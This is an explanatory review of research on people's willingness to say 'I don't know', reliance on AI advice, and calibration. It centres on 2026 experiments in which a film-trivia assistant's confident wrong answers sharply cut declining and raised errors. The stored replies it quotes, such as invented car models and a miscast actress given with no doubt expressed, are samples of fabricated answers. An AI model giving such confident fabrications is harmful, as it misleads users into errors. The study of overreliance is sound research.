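# How consulting a fallible AI assistant changes people's willingness to say "I don't know"

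## Declining to answer, and how reliance on AI is measured

People who are unsure of an answer can often decline to give one. A witness can say she doesn't remember, a student can leave a question blank, and a user of a quiz program can press "skip". Psychologists have studied this choice for decades, mostly in research on memory. A separate line of research, which grew quickly from about 2020, is about how people use advice from artificial intelligence (AI), especially how often they accept wrong advice.

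People now commonly consult an AI assistant about questions on which they have only a weak hunch and are free to say "I don't know". The assistant is typically a chatbot built on a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce fluent prose). Its answer sounds certain but may be wrong. The person then has to decide what to believe, and also whether she knows enough to answer at all. Research on AI advice has dealt mainly with the first decision. The second matters because someone who knows that she doesn't know can look the matter up or ask a colleague, while someone with a wrong answer will probably act on it.

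"Declining to answer" here includes saying "I don't know", leaving a blank and skipping a question. Some papers call it judgment suspension.

### When an answer is worth giving

The most influential account of how people decide whether to answer a question comes from Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*. In their model, a person retrieves the best answer she can find and judges how likely it is to be right. She answers if that judgment reaches a confidence threshold and declines if it falls short.

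Memory, judgment and the threshold for answering can each go wrong separately. A witness who remembers very little but knows which details she can trust will give a short, fully accurate report. Someone with a far better memory can't do this if she can't tell which of her memories are correct, however careful she wants to be.

The right place for the threshold depends on the stakes, meaning the money (or anything else of value) that a person gains by being right and loses by being wrong. Suppose a right answer gains G, a wrong answer loses L, and declining brings nothing. If her best answer has probability p of being right, answering is worth on average

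pG − (1 − p)L.

Declining is worth 0. So answering pays when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

p > L / (G + L).

If wrong answers carry no penalty, L and the threshold are both zero, and any guess with a chance of being right is worth making. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, the threshold is one half, so answering is worthwhile when the answer is more likely right than wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) used equal stakes, with ten cents gained for a right answer and ten cents lost for a wrong one. If a wrong answer loses ten times what a right one gains, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about .91.

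The formula includes only the average monetary payoff. Someone who hates losing will want a higher threshold. People also decline to answer when no money is at risk, because being wrong is embarrassing and they generally assume that whoever asks wants accurate answers. Koriat and Goldsmith's model accounts for this by making the threshold depend on unstated payoffs as well as stated ones.

An experiment by Koriat and Goldsmith helps show how close people come to the ideal. They gave 71 students a test of 60 general-knowledge questions. Some students had to produce the answers themselves and others chose among five options. In the first round, everyone had to answer every question and rate the chance of being right. In the second round, they took the same test again, but they could skip questions and had money at stake. Every student earned one shekel for a right answer. For a wrong answer,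 half the students lost one shekel and the other half lost ten.

The threshold rule fitted 92% of the decisions to answer or skip. The estimated thresholds averaged .61 under equal stakes and .84 under the tenfold penalty, against ideal values of .50 and .91. So the students moved in the right direction but not far enough, a little too cautious when errors were cheap and a little too bold when they were expensive. (The estimation method yields an upper bound on each person's threshold, so some of the excess caution may come from the method.)

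Skipping questions made the answers students gave much more accurate. Among students who produced their own answers under equal stakes, 76% of the answers they chose to give were right, compared with 47% on this kind of test in the round where students had to answer everything. But they also withheld some right answers, so only 38% of all the questions ended up with a correct answer.

Not everyone accepts the framework. *No Special K!* (2007) reported two experiments on questions from the Scholastic Aptitude Test, an American college entrance exam, and analyzed them with signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception. The method separately measures how well people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones and how readily they answer. Koriat and Goldsmith had argued that the usual form of the theory does not fit tests that let people skip questions, and the 2007 paper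 applied a version adapted to judgments about one's own answers. The two sides disagree about how to model the choice to answer or skip, but both keep the idea of a threshold that moves with the penalty.

An assistant can make a person less likely to decline by raising p, her estimate that the answer in front of her is right, or by lowering her threshold for answering. Someone who believes her assistant is right eight times in ten, and who faces equal stakes, is reasonable to give its answer. If the assistant is actually right one time in ten, her mistake is in what she believes about it. Someone else may think the assistant's answer has a 30% chance of being right but write it down anyway because it is on the screen, which means she has lowered her threshold. Counting skipped questions gives the same result in both cases, so a study is unlikely to tell them apart unless it also records confidence.

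### Counting right answers, wrong answers and blanks

When people can decline to answer, "accuracy" becomes ambiguous, so the terms need defining. Coverage is the share of all questions that a person answers. Overall accuracy is the share of all questions, including those declined, that the person answers correctly. Accuracy among answers given is the share of answered questions that the person answers correctly. The error rate is the share of all questions that the person answers incorrectly. Coverage therefore equals overall accuracy plus the error rate.

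A person can get more questions right with an assistant even as a smaller share of her answers is correct. In an invented example, a person working alone answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 30 right, or 50% of those she answers. With an assistant, she answers 98 and gets 40 right, or about 41%.

| Measure | Alone | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 60% | 98% |
| Overall accuracy | 30% | 40% |
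| Accuracy among answers given | 50% | 41% |
| Error rate | 30% | 58% |
| Score at +1 for right, −1 for wrong | 0 | −18 |

A company selling the assistant could truthfully advertise that overall accuracy rose by a third. A hospital thinking of buying it would care more that errors rose from 30 to 58. Both positions are fair, since the company and the hospital weigh errors differently. With the assistant, the person gives 38 more answers, of which, on balance, 10 are right and 28 are wrong. These extra answers have about a 26% chance of being correct, so by the formula above they are worth giving only if the threshold is below .26, which means a wrong answer loses less than about 36% of what a right one gains. She should therefore keep the assistant in a pub quiz with no penalty for guessing, but she is better off without it when a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains.

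Many experiments on AI advice cannot detect this because they use a forced-answer design, in which participants must answer every question. Suppose the same person has to answer all 100 questions alone. She guesses on the 40 she would have skipped and gets a quarter of them right, which brings her total to 40 right out of 100. Suppose she also has to answer everything with the assistant, and gets the last two questions wrong. Her total is again 40. The experimenter reports that the assistant made no difference. That is true in a sense, but 30 of her errors in the unaided condition are forced guesses that she would not have made if she had been allowed to skip questions.

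Koriat and Goldsmith pointed out that when a memory test requires people to answer every question, overall accuracy equals accuracy among the answers given. Such a test can't measure how well people know when to decline to answer.

### Measuring overreliance

Here, overreliance means following wrong AI advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct AI advice. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. All three terms describe what people do. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance somewhat more broadly, as relying on a system beyond its capabilities, which also includes handing over decisions that a person ought to make herself. The narrower definition is enough for questions with known answers.

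The simplest measure of reliance is agreement. The experimenter plants wrong advice on some questions and counts how often people's final answers match it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on advice that combined evaluations of photographs and written specifications, uses the current form of this measure. It scores following and overriding separately for right and wrong advice, which yields four rates. A single agreement rate would not distinguish people who follow only good advice from those who follow all of it.

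Agreement can overstate overreliance, though, because it includes wrong answers people would have given without the advice. Suppose an assistant gives wrong advice on 50 questions and people end up with the same wrong answer on 30 of them. That looks like 60% overreliance, but if they would have given the same answer on 20 of those 30 anyway, the advice misled them on only 10. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) raise this objection in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They think the distinction also matters morally, because talking a doctor out of a correct diagnosis is different from failing to correct a doctor who was already wrong.

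Their remedy is to ask people for one answer before the advice and another after it. Researchers can then calculate the switch fraction, which is the share of answers that people change to match the advice. For numerical estimates, the weight of advice measures how far a person moves toward the advice, as a fraction of the distance between her first estimate and the advice. If she first guesses 100, the assistant suggests 200 and she settles on 150, the weight is one half.

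Neither figure takes account of whether the advice deserved to be followed. Schemmer and colleagues therefore set aside every case in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, and calculate two ratios from the rest. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas, which in words are:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right, the share in which the person changed to the right answer.
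- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong, the share in which the person ended with the right answer.

If a person starts out wrong on 20 questions where the assistant's advice is right, and corrects herself on 15, her relative AI reliance is .75. If she starts out right on 10 questions where the advice is wrong, and keeps her answer on 4, her relative self-reliance is .40. On the other 6, she gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Someone who always copies the assistant scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and someone who always ignores it scores 0 and 1, so neither measure is enough on its own.

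Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively and found little agreement on method. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance, 8 reported underreliance and 10 reported relative AI reliance. But 20 used the two-step procedure, in which participants answered once before seeing the advice and once after.

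Raees and Papangelis set out the possible outcomes in a table. The first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be correct or incorrect, which makes eight combinations, none of which covers a person who declined to answer. Suppose someone first says "I don't know", then reads wrong advice and adopts it. The advice has turned a harmless non-answer into an error, so by any sensible definition she has overrelied. If the experimenter codes her first response as incorrect, she goes in the same row as a person who was wrong all along, and the two ratios leave that row out. Allowing "declined" as a third possibility for the first and final decisions would raise the number of combinations to eighteen.

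Another approach is to drop the first answer and randomly assign participants to work with or without the assistant. The experimenter then compares coverage, accuracy and errors between the groups. In the example with 50 wrong pieces of advice, the unaided group would give the assistant's wrong answer 40% of the time and the aided group 60%, so the effect of the advice is 20 percentage points. Declining is counted as one more type of response. This design also avoids requiring a first answer, which may itself change how people behave. In a second experiment by Koriat and Goldsmith, with 30 students, those who had to answer every question before a round in which they could skip used an average threshold of .75 in that later round, against .56 for those who began with the free round. The difference was statistically clear only on questions chosen to mislead. Because the comparison gives only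 group averages, it cannot identify which person would have declined which question.

All of these measures assume a clear piece of advice and a known right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that neither assumption holds well for chatbots. Advice arrives over many turns, so a person may not accept it at any single moment. A reply can be partly right, and a reader may adopt its framing while rejecting its conclusion. A question about a career or a marriage may have no correct answer to score against. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the assistant's text people keep in their own writing, recording whether they click on sources, and judging reliance by whether they achieve what they set out to do.

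The proposal to judge by results would define overreliance as relying on the assistant and not getting the desired outcome, so a sensible decision to rely on it would count as overreliance if it turned out badly through bad luck. Ibrahim and colleagues also concede that evidence of harm from overreliance on chatbots consists largely of isolated cases, which they attribute partly to a lack of good measures. They may be right, but the lack of measures is not evidence of how common the problem is. Short factual questions avoid most of these difficulties, which makes them useful in experiments, but for the same reason the results may not apply to long conversations.

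### Calibration and discrimination

Whether declining helps depends on how good people's confidence is, and confidence can be good in two quite different ways.

Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches the share of their answers that are correct. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, Koch (2026) gives the usual example of a well-calibrated person, who reports 70% confidence across a set of judgments and is right on about 70% of them. Someone who reports the same confidence but is right on only 50% is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

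Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose two people each answer ten questions and get five right. The first rates every answer at 50%. She is perfectly calibrated, but her ratings can't help her decide which questions to skip, because any confidence threshold would let through all ten answers or none. The second rates her five right answers at 95% and her five wrong ones at 85%. She is badly overconfident, but if she answered only when her confidence was at least 90%, she would give only the five right answers.

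Discrimination therefore matters most for declining, and calibration matters for setting the threshold in the right place. The second person would still do badly at equal stakes if she used the textbook threshold of one half, because her confidence in all ten answers is above it.

Koriat and Goldsmith's second experiment shows what happens when discrimination fails. They mixed ordinary questions with deceptive ones, which bring a wrong answer easily to mind. For example, many people confidently say that the capital of Australia is Sydney, when it is Canberra. The correlation between confidence and being right, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was .90 on the ordinary questions and .26 on the deceptive ones. The students still trusted their confidence, and used much the same threshold for both kinds.

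On the ordinary questions, students got 28% right when they had to answer everything. When they could skip questions, 75% of the answers they gave were right. On the deceptive questions, skipping raised accuracy only from 12% to 21%, although students were penalized for each error and needed 50% to break even. The deceptive questions were also harder, so Koriat and Goldsmith tested equally hard questions that were not deceptive. Students got 11% of these right when they had to answer everything, and skipping raised the accuracy of the answers they gave to 63%. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain the small gain on the deceptive questions. People can skip questions they know are hard, but they have no reason to skip a deceptive question because the wrong answer feels right.

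A fluent assistant that is wrong could plausibly make people confident in a wrong answer to an ordinary question, as "Sydney" does when people are asked for the capital of Australia. Koch describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, with 301 participants, that is consistent with this. Longer explanations from a language model raised people's confidence in its answers but did not make them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

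### Why trust questionnaires do not measure reliance

Trust is an attitude and reliance is an act, and people can have either without the other. You may distrust your bank's adviser and still conclude that his suggestion is the best one available, or think highly of him and turn down a particular idea. Many studies nonetheless ask people how much they trust an assistant, which is much easier than measuring how much they rely on it.

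In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a questionnaire about trust and intended reliance correlated with following the AI's advice at r = .425, accounting for about 18% of the variation in behavior. The same paper reports negative correlations within the separate explanation conditions, −.35 in two of the three, so even the direction of the correlation depends on how one groups the data. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a study based on interviews and on students thinking aloud, found students who relied heavily on AI answers even though they had little faith in them, citing made-up facts and weak mathematics. The paper attributes this to the social side of asking, because what draws students to a source is partly separate from how competent they think it is.

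Reported trust may be a weak predictor of reliance partly because of when it is measured. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that in earlier studies a person's general tendency to trust did not predict their reliance on AI, and proposes that trust reported just before a decision should predict it better. Even if that is right, a high trust score doesn't show whether the person should have followed the advice. For this reason, *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires about AI use, recommends distinguishing trust, reliance and dependency.

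*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest gap between how reliable people say an AI assistant is and how often they follow it. In the first experiment, students discussed five two-option questions with a chatbot. For one group, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer on the first four questions, and the screen showed the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which the student had been especially unsure about, the chatbot again argued against the student's own choice. These students followed the chatbot on 61% of the final questions, even though they afterwards rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7.

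That 61% is not strictly a rate of overreliance, since the chatbot could be arguing for either the right or the wrong answer on the last question. The students also earned nothing for being right. They had no idea which of the two options was correct and thought the chatbot was a poor adviser, so some might have preferred to say "I don't know", but they had no way to decline.

The ratings did carry some information, however. In a second experiment, nobody told the students which answers were correct. They followed a chatbot that had always been wrong about as readily as one that had always been right, yet they correctly estimated that the bad one had made more false statements. Jones and colleagues conclude that people often register evidence about an adviser's quality without acting on it. A questionnaire can detect such suspicion, but researchers need a record of people's answers to tell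 whether it stopped them from following the advice.

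## An earlier comparison: internet access made people decline slightly more

*Answers at Your Fingertips*, a 2015 paper by Amanda Ferguson, David McLean and Evan Risko of the University of Waterloo in Canada, tested whether internet access changes what people claim to know. People with access said "I don't know" slightly more often, whereas Marcoccia and colleagues found in 2026 that AI advice made people say it less.

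### The Waterloo experiment

In Risko's *Access to the Internet influences our willingness to answer questions*, about 100 people worked through general-knowledge questions such as "What is the capital of France?" and said for each one whether they knew the answer. With or without internet access, people who said they knew had to give the answer. Without access, people who said they didn't know went on to the next question, but with access they had to look the answer up first.

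Accounts differ on whether all the participants had internet access. According to University of Waterloo's *Access to the Internet makes us less willing to say we know*, participants had access "for half of the study", which suggests that everyone worked both with and without it. Brueck (2015), in *How The Internet Is Making People Doubt Themselves*, writes that half the group had access. If the university's version is right, each person's answers with access can be compared with their own answers without it, which makes a small difference easier to detect.

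People with internet access were about 5% more likely to say that they didn't know. If people without access said so on 40% of questions, those with access would have said so on 42% if the 5% is relative, or 45% if it is in percentage points.

People with access gave fewer correct answers, but a larger share of the answers they gave were correct, according to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Internet Access Makes Us Less Willing to Rely on Knowledge*. They must also have given fewer wrong answers, since they answered fewer questions and got a smaller share of those wrong. In an invented example, a person without access answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 48 right, or 80%. With access, she answers 55 and gets 46 right, or about 84%. Her errors fall from 12 to 9, and she gives up two right answers, which she then finds by searching.

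Ferguson, McLean and Risko also measured feeling-of-knowing, a person's sense that they know something, whether or not they can recall it. In some contexts, people with internet access felt that they knew less, which explained part but not all of their greater reluctance to answer. So access seems to have worked in both ways the threshold account allows, by making people less sure of what they knew and by making them want to be surer before they answered. This division between the two effects is tentative because the researchers measured feeling-of-knowing but did not manipulate it.

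### Why people might decline more when they can search

The researchers offered two explanations. One is that wrongly claiming to know something is less acceptable when the right answer is easy to find. Brueck reports that Risko compared the internet to having a very smart friend at hand, and there is little reason to guess when you can ask such a friend. The other is that finding out is pleasant. A search can confirm a hunch or satisfy curiosity, and Risko suggests that expecting this might weaken people's desire to risk a wrong answer of their own.

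People with internet access said "I don't know" more often, even though they then had to search for the answer, while claiming to know let them move on faster. A wish to avoid effort would have made them decline less often. The search requirement also means that the two conditions differed in more than access. An experiment that made searching optional might find a larger or smaller effect.

Being more cautious is also sensible for anyone who wants to end up with the right answer. Without a search, the alternative to answering is a blank, worth nothing. With one, the alternative is an answer that is probably right. Let s be the chance that a search leads to the right answer and c the cost of searching in time and effort, with G the gain from a right answer and L the loss from a wrong one, as before. If p is the chance that her own answer is right, she should rely on it only when

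p > s − c / (G + L).

If ten cents is at stake either way, a search succeeds 95% of the time and the effort of searching is worth two cents, people should answer only when they are more than 85% sure (.95 − .10). Without the search, the threshold would be 50%. Someone who is 70% sure should therefore search if they can and answer if they can't. Compared with that shift in the threshold, a 5% change looks modest. Perhaps people were rarely between 50% and 85% sure, since most are certain of answers like the capital of France. Or perhaps they found searching more of a nuisance than the two cents assumed here.

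No direct replication of the Waterloo experiment seems to have appeared. The nearest recent parallel is *Availability of Help in Solving Compound Remote Associates Problems Increases the Response Criterion* (Deeva and Vladimirov, 2026), in which 40 Russian psychology students attempted word puzzles. Each puzzle showed three words, and the student had to find a fourth that goes with all of them. For "work", "sample" and "chemistry", the answer is *opyt*, which in Russian means both "experience" and "experiment". The students had no help in the first phase but could ask for an additional clue in the second.

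People working on a hard problem usually lower their standards for an answer as time passes, and after a minute will give one they would have rejected after ten seconds. The students' standards fell more slowly when help was available. This was true even of answers they gave without using the help, so being able to ask seems to have slowed the decline. But the phase with help always came second, so practice or tiredness may explain some of the difference.

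*It's Time to Opt Out* (Ackerman, 2026) reports three experiments in which 596 people could opt out of difficult questions by choosing an option variously labeled "don't know", "skip" or "help". How often they opted out depended on the task and the incentives, but they gave up at about the same level of confidence whatever the label. This is compatible with the Russian result, which concerns the confidence people need before they give an answer. It suggests that access to help can change how often people decline without changing the point at which they give up.

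Ackerman also argues that people generally decline too rarely. In her earlier research on word puzzles, people declined about 25% of the time, though only 55% of the solutions they submitted were right. On misleading mathematics and logic problems, they declined 7% of the time and solved about 35%. Whether declining this rarely is a mistake depends on the consequences of an error. Ackerman is mainly concerned about time, because people spend the most time on the hardest questions and gain the least from them. If people do decline too rarely, internet access in 2015 pushed them in a useful direction.

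### Searching raises people's opinion of what they know

In the same year, Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) reported what looks like the opposite, based on nine experiments on how searching online affects people's view of their own knowledge. WVTF's *Searching Online May Make You Think You're Smarter Than You Are* describes the basic procedure. Participants first answered questions such as "How does a zipper work?", and only half could use the internet. Then everyone rated how well they could answer questions on unrelated subjects, such as how tornadoes form. Those who had searched rated themselves higher.

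Follow-up experiments addressed the obvious objections. The two groups rated themselves alike beforehand, so the searchers had not started out more confident. The searchers still rated themselves higher when the researchers told one group to search for a particular *Scientific American* page and sent the other straight to it, so better information did not explain the difference. The effect also remained when the researchers reworded the question to make clear that it was about a person's own knowledge, without the internet. Ratings rose even when filters kept every relevant result out of people's searches, which is hard to explain by anything the searchers learned.

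Fisher's explanation draws on transactive memory, in which people who live or work together divide up what they remember. One partner can rely on the other to remember birthdays, for example, while remembering how the boiler works for both of them. This works well as long as both keep track of who knows what. Fisher thinks that people lose track when they rely on the internet instead of a partner, and come to treat what they can look up as something they know themselves.

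Mattes and Pieschl (2022) point out in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks* that Fisher, Goddu and Keil never measured how well people could explain anything, so they could show that searching raised self-ratings but not that the higher ratings were wrong.

### How well the findings have held up

Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated the basic effect of searching on self-ratings across four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. Fisher, Smiley and Grillo (2021), in *Information without knowledge*, found that people who searched for material learned less of it than people who didn't have to search, yet felt at least as confident.

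The effect looks smaller when people's confidence is compared with their performance. Mattes and Pieschl had 166 people write explanations with and without the internet, and rate on a seven-point scale how confident they were that the answer was good. Independent raters then scored the answers. People overestimated themselves by 0.60 points with the internet and 0.25 without it before writing, and by 0.55 and 0.25 afterwards. The standardized differences were 0.19 before writing and 0.16 afterwards, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small. The standardized difference was 0.55 in Pieschl's earlier experiment, which they set out to replicate. Both of the new differences are statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. People judged themselves more accurately when they saw in advance how the raters would score their answers,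 so some of the overestimation may have come from not knowing what counted as a good explanation.

The evidence is weaker that the effect carries over to unrelated subjects, which was the most striking part of the 2015 result. When 184 people answered two unrelated sets of explanatory questions, using the internet led them to overestimate themselves on the set they were working on, but using it for the first set had no effect on the second.

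Experiments by Ward (2021) help show when searching online raises confidence. On moderately difficult questions, people who had used Google were more confident in their own knowledge and thought they had better memories, according to a British Psychological Society summary. On easy questions, using Google made no difference. On hard ones, it changed only people's predictions of how well they would later do without it. PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* describes another of the experiments, in which Google's results took 25 seconds to appear. People who used this slow version were no more confident than people who had not used Google. The delay gave them time to search their own memories first, and presumably to notice when they didn't know the answer.

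Hamilton and Qi found much the same in 2023 with the answer boxes at the top of search results. People who immediately saw the box rated their own knowledge higher than people who saw it after a delay or not at all.

Two attempts have failed to replicate a finding that Risko names as background to the Waterloo experiment. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner reported in 2011 that difficult questions automatically bring computers and search engines to mind, so that words like "Google" become more distracting. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a database of replications, records a failed attempt from 2018. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a Google Stroop Effect* reports a second failure, with 117 participants. The Waterloo result doesn't depend on this finding, since its participants already knew they would have to use the internet. But it rests on a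 single experiment with a small effect, and should itself be replicated.

### Why the two results are compatible

With the internet at hand, Waterloo's participants seem to have become more modest and Fisher's less modest, but their tasks differed. Waterloo's participants decided whether to risk a wrong answer to a question they were about to look up. Fisher's participants had finished searching and rated how well they could explain something else, without being tested on it right away.

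The same person could easily do both in one afternoon. Asked for the capital of Mongolia, she thinks it is Ulaanbaatar but checks because checking is easy. An hour and several searches later, she feels well informed and gives a high rating to her understanding of how tornadoes form. The two judgments are compatible because she makes them at different times about different things.

The findings on feeling-of-knowing are harder to reconcile. It fell in some contexts in Waterloo, but Lew and Flanagin (2024) found that it rises during a web search, and that this rise makes people rate their ability to find information more highly. Timing may explain the difference. Before a search, people may feel they know little compared with what is on the internet, and once they have the answer, they may feel they nearly knew it all along. Testing this conjecture would require an experiment that measured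 the same people's feeling-of-knowing before and after they searched.

### When the answer comes before the decision

In the Waterloo experiment, people had to say from memory whether they knew the answer before they saw anything from the internet. Saying "I don't know" took a little more effort, but it let them run a search that would probably give them the right answer, so they had good reason to admit when they had only a weak hunch.

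A chatbot's answer is often on the screen before the person has to commit to one. To say "I don't know" then, she has to set aside an answer she already has, and she gains nothing by doing so. She may also never find out what she would have said on her own. Fisher wrote of searching online, in an email to NPR for a story carried by WVTF, "We are not forced to face our own ignorance and ask for help". The Waterloo procedure did force people to do this for each question, which may be part of why they became more cautious.

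Ward's results with slow searches suggest that the order matters, although Ward measured confidence, not whether people declined to answer. With a chatbot, the order depends on how a person uses it. Someone who consults it only after admitting she doesn't know is in much the same position as the Waterloo participants, except that the chatbot may be a worse source. If she reads its answer first, she has to judge whether she knows something while looking at a confident statement of it.

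## Five experiments in which AI advice displaced "I don't know"

In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues reported five online experiments on what people do when they can read an AI's answer before giving their own. The 3,132 participants were asked six hard questions about films and could decline any of them. Some had an AI assistant that was nearly always wrong. With no money at stake, participants without the assistant declined 17% to 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment, and those with it declined 1% to 6%. In the last three experiments, other participants had money at stake, and those with the assistant declined only a little more often.

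### Questions the assistant would get wrong

It is sensible to stop saying "I don't know" when a reliable source has told you the answer. To rule out that explanation, Marcoccia and colleagues needed advice that people would do better to ignore, so they asked about small visual details in films. They reasoned that few people write about such details online, so a language model that learns mostly from online text would probably make up an answer.

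The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, though participants never saw its name. It was easy to connect to the survey software, and it got these questions wrong almost every time. StepFun built it mainly for coding, mathematics and tasks that use other software, and it recalls facts less reliably. According to *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the company's technical report, the base version (the model before the training that turns it into an assistant) scored 31.6% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

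The model answered live in the first experiment, Study 1a. The researchers saved three of its replies to each question, and in the four later experiments the survey software showed one of them at random.

| Question | Stored replies (shortened) | Answers scored as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Animal on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix* | Boar; crocodile; wolf | Sea monster, monster, griffin, dragon, bird |
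| Agatha's signature hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* | Finger waves; two braids wound into buns or loops above the ears; loose waves | Crown, milkmaid, German, Heidi or halo braid; a braid around her head |
| Color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* | Blue; yellow with black trim; white with dark blue trim | White and red; white; red |
| Vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway* | 2007 Fiat 500; Alfa Romeo Giulia; 1960 Fiat 600 | 2008 blue Toyota Aygo; also "a car", "an old car", "a Toyota" and similar |
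| Color of the turtle in *Momo* | Grey; yellow with black patterns; green | Green; brown; blue |
| Asenath's pet in *Joseph: King of Dreams* | Monkey; falcon; dove | Cat |

The replies were one or two sentences long, with enough detail to sound informed. In one, the crocodile on the ship "ties into the film's Egyptian setting". In another, Monica is played by Monica Bellucci, though the actress is actually Paola Cortellesi. None of the 18 replies expressed any doubt. The three replies to each question contradicted one another, which would have warned anyone who read them all, but each participant saw only one.

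Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and earned a base fee of 30 pence. The researchers randomly assigned them to have the assistant or not, and excluded anyone who had taken part in an earlier experiment. In Studies 1a to 3, participants with the assistant chose whether to consult it on each question. In Study 4, its answer appeared beside every question. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance for every experiment except Study 1b, which was nearly identical to Study 1a.

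### What counted as declining

Participants typed their answers freely, so two of the authors decided by hand which ones amounted to "I don't know". They counted blanks, admissions of ignorance and random typing as declining to answer. They counted any real attempt as an answer, even one as tentative as "green?". The two coders agreed almost every time. They had planned to check their work with two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but found both unreliable at the task.

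The coders knew what they hoped to find and do not report whether they could see which group an answer came from, so an independent check would have been useful. But the coding rule leaves so little to judgment that bias could hardly produce a gap of 30 or 40 percentage points.

Counting random typing as declining is more debatable, because someone who hits a few keys to collect her 30 pence has not judged that she doesn't know the answer. Random assignment should make careless people equally common in both groups, but those with an assistant could copy its reply almost as easily as type nonsense. Some of the drop in declining may therefore have had little to do with knowledge. The rule also misses any change in how tentatively people answered. If someone who would have written "green?" alone wrote "yellow" after consulting the assistant, neither answer would count as declining, even though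 the person had become less cautious.

### How far declining fell

In Study 1a, with 314 participants, people without the assistant declined to answer 36% of the questions and people with it declined 6%. The model failed to respond to about one request in ten, so Marcoccia and colleagues ran Study 1b with 310 new participants and stored replies. This time, people without the assistant declined 44% and people with it declined 3%.

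The failed requests may fully explain why people with the assistant declined 6% of the time in Study 1a but only 3% in Study 1b. A participant who got no reply was in much the same position as one who had no assistant. If participants who got no reply declined 36% of the time, a failure rate of one in ten would raise the overall rate by three to four percentage points, about the difference between the two studies.

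In the three larger experiments, the researchers also scored answers as right or wrong. The table shows percentages of all questions for participants without stakes. The percentage answered wrongly is 100 minus the percentages declined and answered correctly.

| Experiment | Advice | Declined: without AI / with AI | Correct: without AI / with AI | Wrong: without AI / with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
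| Study 1a | Live, on request | 35.7 / 6.4 | not reported | not reported |
| Study 1b | Stored, on request | 43.6 / 2.6 | not reported | not reported |
| Study 2 | Stored, on request | 17.3 / 1.4 | 27.6 / 10.0 | 55.1 / 88.6 |
| Study 3 | Stored, on request | 31.7 / 1.7 | 27.8 / 10.5 | 40.5 / 87.8 |
| Study 4 | Stored, unasked | 34.5 / 1.2 | 27.1 / 7.2 | 38.4 / 91.6 |

In Study 4, the advice appeared without participants asking for it, and they declined to answer only 1% of the time, about as rarely as when people had to request the advice. Feeling bound to use advice they had requested therefore can't explain why these participants so rarely declined.

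When people could choose whether to consult the AI, they nearly always did, on average for 5.4 of the six questions in Study 2 and 5.3 in Study 3. Marcoccia and colleagues attribute the drop in "I don't know" responses to "merely having access to AI", but since almost everyone used it, the experiments mostly show what people do after reading an answer. To isolate the effect of access, researchers would have to ask people whether they know the answer before letting them look it up, as the Waterloo experiment did with the internet. In that experiment, people with internet access said "I don't know" slightly more often.

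Unaided rates of "I don't know" vary much more than the aided ones, from 17% in Study 2 to 44% in Study 1b, although the questions were the same. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that people guessed more in Study 2 because they had to rate their confidence after every question, which no other experiment required. Unaided participants in Study 2 answered 83% of the questions and got 27.6% of all the questions right, while those in Study 3 answered only 68% and got 27.8% right. The comparison is loose because different people signed up for each experiment, but it suggests that the unaided participants in Study 3 lost almost no right answers by declining more often. Of the answers they gave, 41% were right, compared with 33% in Study 2.

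### Where the added errors came from

In Study 3, the assistant more than doubled the error rate, from 40.5% to 87.8% of all questions. The share of questions people declined fell by 30.0 percentage points and the share they answered correctly fell by 17.3, which together make up the 47.3-point increase in errors. By simple accounting, nearly two thirds of the added errors correspond to questions people would otherwise have declined, and the rest to questions they would have got right. The split in Study 4 is similar, with 33.3 points from fewer declined questions and 19.9 from fewer correct answers. In Study 2, where people seldom declined even without help, the corresponding figures are 15.9 and 17.6.

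This accounting uses group averages, so it can't show what happened to any particular answer. Some people who would have declined may have copied a reply that was right. If so, the assistant must have made people miss more questions they would have got right on their own.

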